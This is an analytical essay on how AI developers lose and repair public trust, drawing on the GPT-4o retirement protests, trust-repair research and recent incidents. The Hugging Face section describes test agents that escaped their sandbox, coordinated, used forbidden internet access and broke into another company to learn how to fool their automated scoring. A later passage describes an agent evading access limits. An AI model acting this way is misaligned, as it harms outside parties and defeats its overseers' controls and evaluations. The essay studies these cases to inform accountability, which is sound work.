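OpenAI had other grounds for concern. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* that the company conceded "our 4o model fell short" in recognising some users' distress. OpenAI also said that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which are probably common among attached users. People in the April trial had liked an update that OpenAI soon withdrew as unsafe and unpleasant, which suggested that popularity was a poor guide to a model's safety. But the #keep4o campaign began after that withdrawal,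 so its members weren't defending the withdrawn version.

The evidence gives OpenAI good reason to retrain a model or help people move gradually to a safer one, but weaker reason to switch a model off suddenly, because it doesn't show that doing so helps people who are attached to the model. Earlier research that Lai reviews found that some users of Soulmate, a companion app, experienced its shutdown as a death.

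Measures against emotional reliance protect the user herself, unlike a block on weapons questions, which protects other people. Users can therefore object that they know better than OpenAI what is good for them, and some did. One compared the company to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate. However, someone in the middle of a crisis may be unable to judge well whether a chatbot is helping.

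### Did the newer models have less empathy?

Many protesters said that the newer models were cold. In March, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by giving three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. The scripts included panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot. Each model went through every script five times, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 responses from 1 to 10.

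| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

The models did not differ significantly in empathy on the test. The newer models detected crises more reliably but more often gave advice that they should have left to a professional. The largest differences appeared within single conversations. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

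Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's responses varied more, and that users remembered the best ones. This is speculative. GPT-4o did vary much more in how well it recognised crises, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and o4-mini never had such a following. They attribute this to few people using o4-mini for conversation.

The result is also weaker evidence against the protesters than the paper's title implies. Nearly all the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, which makes real differences harder to detect. The imaginary users never reacted to what the models wrote, and no human clinician checked the scores. The first author founded the company that owns the scoring system. The study also used GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's programming interface, while most protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the larger GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

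A model can also acknowledge a user's feelings well but in a tone the user finds cold. OpenAI said that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and it changed the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response. So users could have been right that they had lost something they valued, even if it wasn't empathy as Keeman and Keeman measured it.

### Did users reject the safety reason or the way OpenAI made the change?

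OpenAI presented both the removal of GPT-4o in August and its retirement in February as product decisions, so users could hardly have rejected a safety reason. The bluntest safety argument for retirement came from Roon, the OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* under a pseudonym. Wu reports that in November 2025 Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" on X and said he hoped it would die soon, in a post that was later deleted. Users who saw the post could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI had given all its reasons. Many of them dealt with OpenAI mainly through GPT-4o, so they may also have taken the remark as contempt.

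The rerouting in September is a better test, because OpenAI did give a safety reason for it. Wu's category for interventions in model behaviour includes rerouting, other safety mechanisms and changes to settings. Among the posts that opposed these interventions, 39% said that the alternatives were inadequate, 30% cited conversational style or the quality of answers, and 15% cited users' rights, compared with 50% of posts that demanded more control over the choice of model. People who objected to rerouting seem to have complained more about the responses they got than about OpenAI's right to intervene.

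Some users disputed that their attachment was harmful. About 13% of posts that made a demand objected to stigma, including descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. The most common reason users gave for keeping the model was a trusting relationship with it, which is close to what OpenAI regards as a warning sign. But a post about the comfort someone gets from GPT-4o doesn't show whether that person has withdrawn from friends, so the user and the company could both be right.

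There is stronger evidence that users objected to how OpenAI made the changes. They repeatedly complained about the lack of notice, choice and explanation, which all affect whether people think a procedure is fair. In August, OpenAI gave most users no time to prepare, three months after promising to communicate better about updates. Altman had said users would get "plenty of notice", but in January OpenAI gave individuals 15 days, while business customers had 64 days for their Custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list longer notice periods for later retirements, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. OpenAI may have learned from the protest, though it didn't say so.

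However, handling the change better might not have been enough to prevent protest. OpenAI gave notice of the February retirement, explained it and offered replacements adjusted to suit GPT-4o's users, yet Wu counted more posts around that date than in August. If users had objected mainly to how the change was made, protest should arguably have fallen. The increase may also have had other causes, since the retirement looked final, the campaign had had six months to organise, and OpenAI's reversal in August had shown that protest could work. Still, many users seem to have wanted to keep GPT-4o itself, so more notice would not have satisfied them.

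Neither study measured whether people believed OpenAI's claims about emotional reliance, so their results don't show how many would have accepted the retirement for that reason. OpenAI was in a better position to find out. Before announcing the retirement date, it could have asked the people who still chose GPT-4o every day whether they would give it up for their own safety or for someone else's, and how much time they would need.

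## How can trust be repaired after a safety failure?

OpenAI lengthened some of its notice periods after the GPT-4o protests, but a better policy may not win back people who felt betrayed. In 1993 Paul Slovic argued that trust builds slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it, which he called the asymmetry principle. If he was right, an AI developer might need years of good conduct to make up for one serious failure.

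### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 invented news items about the managers of a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would change their trust. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records were among the most damaging items. The item that raised trust most was about a local board with the authority to close the plant.

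The gap between the effects of bad and good news on trust depends on which events the researchers chose, since a falsified record is more striking than a year without problems. It also depends on what people already think of the industry. Eiser and White describe an experiment that attributed the same 12 events to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, while the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry.

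For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still counted for more than good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also reports evidence from two surveys that both the kind of news and people's initial trust matter.

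Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Opposition grew only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. However, the survey measured attitudes to a technology, and the accident happened at somebody else's plant, so trust in the company responsible for a disaster could fall much further.

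AI developers are probably closer to the nuclear industry's position than to the pharmaceutical industry's. Most Americans already distrust the people who run AI companies, so a failure confirms what they believe, and they can easily dismiss a success. But some kinds of good news may raise trust more than others. In a small experiment about nuclear plant managers, Eiser and White compared the effects of single events and general policies on trust. The table shows the average change in trust, up or down, with a maximum of 3.

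| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| A single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| A general policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In a study of invented managers, a good policy raised participants' trust about as much as a bad one lowered it, perhaps because a policy covers many future occasions. After a failure, a developer might gain more trust from a permanent rule about testing than from one good test result. But customers have reason to doubt that a company will follow its policies just after a failure, whereas the participants had no reason to doubt that the managers would follow theirs.

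### Apologise or deny?

The company also has to decide what to say about the failure. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 business students a video of a job interview. The applicant, a tax accountant, learned that her former employer had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she didn't know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

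Students generally trusted the job candidate more if she apologised when the accusation concerned her competence, but more if she denied it when it concerned her integrity. This pattern appeared in their ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence. Neither response fully restored trust to the level that a separate group of students had reported before hearing the accusation.

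Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. Most people think that a skilled person sometimes makes mistakes, so admitting one does little harm to someone's reputation for skill, and a promise to improve is somewhat reassuring. But they also think that an honest person never cheats, so they see someone who admits to even one deliberate deception as dishonest, and a promise to be honest in future doesn't change their minds.

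In a second experiment, with 444 students, an official ruling followed the applicant's answer. If the ruling found her guilty, students trusted her more when she had apologised, and if it cleared her, they trusted her more when she had denied the charge. But students who learned that she had cheated on purpose trusted her almost as much, on most measures, when she had lied about it as when she had confessed.

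*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two more laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, which found that refusing to comment was a poor response to either kind of accusation. Fuoli et al. say experiments have consistently found that denial works better after failures of integrity, but the three papers they cite come from overlapping teams. They also note that researchers who study how companies handle crises have generally favoured apology.

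The students had only the accountant's word and the ruling to go on, but an AI developer has hundreds of employees who may know what happened and could tell a journalist. If the company denies a deliberate breach and is later found out, the false denial is a second breach.

The accountant filed the same incorrect return in every version of the video, so the students were reacting to how the error was explained. This gives developers a reason to describe every failure as a lack of skill. Anthropic called the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 a wrong trade-off, which suggests an error of judgement, while its critics called it sabotage. The apology's effect probably depended on which description people believed.

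### Four stages of repair

Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz study trust in organisations. In 2009, Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argued that a single statement rarely repairs trust in a whole organisation, and proposed four stages:

1. In the immediate response, leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and stop any known cause of harm.
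2. In the diagnosis, the organisation finds out what went wrong throughout the organisation, and publishes the findings.
3. In the reform stage, it apologises for whatever the diagnosis shows was its fault, compensates those it harmed and changes how it works.
4. In the evaluation, it checks whether the changes worked and corrects them if they didn't.

According to Reuters Events, the two researchers later gave the first stage a limit of 24 to 72 hours and advised organisations to consider delaying an apology until they know who was responsible. Gillespie and Dietz expect trust to suffer if the diagnosis comes so early that it is wrong, or so late that people fill the gap with rumours.

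An organisation that failed through incompetence is likely to benefit most from showing its skill. After a failure of integrity or benevolence, controls that prevent a repeat probably work better than a show of good behaviour, because a dishonest company can also behave well for a while. Controls should also build more trust if the organisation adopts them voluntarily, since people may expect it to look for ways around rules that someone else imposed.

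This theory is about employees' trust in their employer. The 2009 article based it on earlier research and on cases such as the Enron fraud, but didn't test it. In *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey later examined how a British utility company used investigations, apologies and reforms after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. A single case can't show how much trust would have returned without these measures.

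### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, under weaker safeguards than its customers get. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the isolated test environment, coordinated with one another, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI responded quickly once it knew what had happened. Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. But the agents had done most of the damage between 11 and 13 July, so for about a week OpenAI didn't know it had anything to disclose.

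The diagnosis took another five weeks. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from AI, would assess how the models had behaved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August and the outside researchers published a 91-page one the same day.

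The outside report explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI couldn't have done credibly by itself. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and METR called this access an excellent precedent. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so they could fool it, whereas press accounts had often said that the agents were looking for the answers.

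However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of the company's teams noticed some of it in late May, including forbidden internet access, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

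The outside researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why its managers didn't stop them sooner. If the team's warning got lost between departments, the company was disorganised, but if managers understood the warning and carried on to save time, they were reckless, and better monitoring wouldn't be enough to restore trust in them. Forlini also notes that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and that its report was less technical than Hugging Face's.

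OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out reforms to the security of the company's research systems, the monitoring of models' reasoning, the training of models to stay within their limits, and the company's response to incidents. The report also concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That may reassure customers, but it also means that OpenAI already had suitable safeguards and hadn't used them in its own laboratory. The company says it wanted to find out what the models could do without them.

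OpenAI also delayed training, which was more expensive than publishing a plan. In August it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. No regulator had ordered this, so on Gillespie and Dietz's account it should have done more to repair trust than a forced pause. But OpenAI also decided when to resume, and it started that run two days after publishing the report, which left outsiders little time to judge whether the reforms were adequate.

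Soon after the reforms, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days it said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Gillespie and Dietz warn that even a minor lapse can seriously damage efforts to repair trust, because people who have just lost trust are looking for signs that nothing has changed.

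The September lapse is ambiguous, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more problems. In the spring, agents got around the limits for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. If OpenAI caught the September agent quickly, its monitoring had improved even though its containment had failed again. Outsiders could judge this better if OpenAI published how long each breach went unnoticed.

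In another case, involving a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, OpenAI told the government weeks after learning of the incident. It had told Hugging Face within about a day of discovering that break-in. The delay could have an innocent explanation, such as the time needed to establish what an agent had done, but in the meantime the government couldn't look for damage or warn anyone. The delay also affects how people interpret OpenAI's quick admission in July. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI might soon have had to answer for it anyway.

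### When a developer changes a promise

A developer can also lose trust without an accident. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

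Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added other commitments, including published safety plans and regular risk reports. Critics replied that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition, and that a promise to pause means little if it lapses when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

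Anthropic's argument may well be correct, but the company could have made it at the time of the original pledge, since it had competitors then too. Either Anthropic misjudged how hard the promise would be to keep, which is a failure of competence, or it never firmly intended to keep it, which is a failure of integrity. Outsiders can't easily tell which. Even a failure of competence makes Anthropic's other promises less credible, because the company could have misjudged those as well.

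Announcing the change was still better than quietly breaking the pledge. Anthropic's customers lost the protection, but they could read the new policy before the company ever had to decide whether to pause, so nobody misled them about whether they were still protected. The pharmacy chain's compliance officer had no such warning before his supplier broke its promise about notice.

Neither an apology nor another promise that Anthropic could rewrite would do much to repair this sort of breach. According to Gillespie and Dietz's theory, a control would work better. Slovic's respondents gave the most credit to a plant that a local board could close, and an AI developer could give an outside body the power to stop a training run. Anthropic's objection would still apply if only one company did this. A law binding all the large developers would resolve it, at least within one country.

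### Is candour punished?

A company that reports its failures gives critics material that a more secretive competitor withholds. Gillespie and Dietz accept that full disclosure may lower trust at first, particularly if it reveals dishonesty or indifference. They expect voluntary disclosure to make up for this by showing that the company is honest, but they say the question needs more research.

The experiment with the accountant gives some reason to worry that developers will hide failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 20 points of trust if it admits a failure and 50 if it hides the failure and is exposed. A developer that cares only about trust will then hide the failure if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 40% (20/50). But if people punish an exposed lie hardly more than a confession, as the students did after a deliberate breach, exposure might lose the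 developer only 22 points. It would then hide the failure unless it thought the chance of exposure was above about 91% (20/22). Kim and colleagues conclude that managers may need to reward honesty more, or punish lies more, than people do by instinct.

Admissions that nobody could have forced are the best evidence of a developer's candour. OpenAI's statement that one of its teams had seen warning signs in May is better evidence of this than its admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because outsiders would have found it much harder to discover what that team knew.

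Counting incidents can also mislead people about which developer is safer. The table compares two imaginary developers over a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 100 |
| Share the developer detected | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents detected | 36 | 20 |
| Share of those it published | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents published | 36 | 10 |

Developer B had two and a half times as many incidents as Developer A, but a newspaper that counted published reports would find more than three times as many at A. A law requiring both companies to publish every incident they detected would only partly correct this. B would publish 20 incidents and A 36, so B would still look safer because it searches less thoroughly. A fair comparison also needs to account for how much of its models' activity each company monitors, and ideally the same outside team would search both.

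Surveys could show whether the public punishes candour in practice, but the polls taken before and after the Hugging Face incident asked different questions. Comparing them can't show how much trust OpenAI lost over the incident, let alone how much it would have lost by keeping quiet. The researchers who measured the effect of Chernobyl happened to send out their first questionnaire just before the accident. A pollster who asked the same people the same question about each large developer every month would always have a recent baseline, and could compare how trust changed after a company reported its own failure with how it changed after someone else exposed one.
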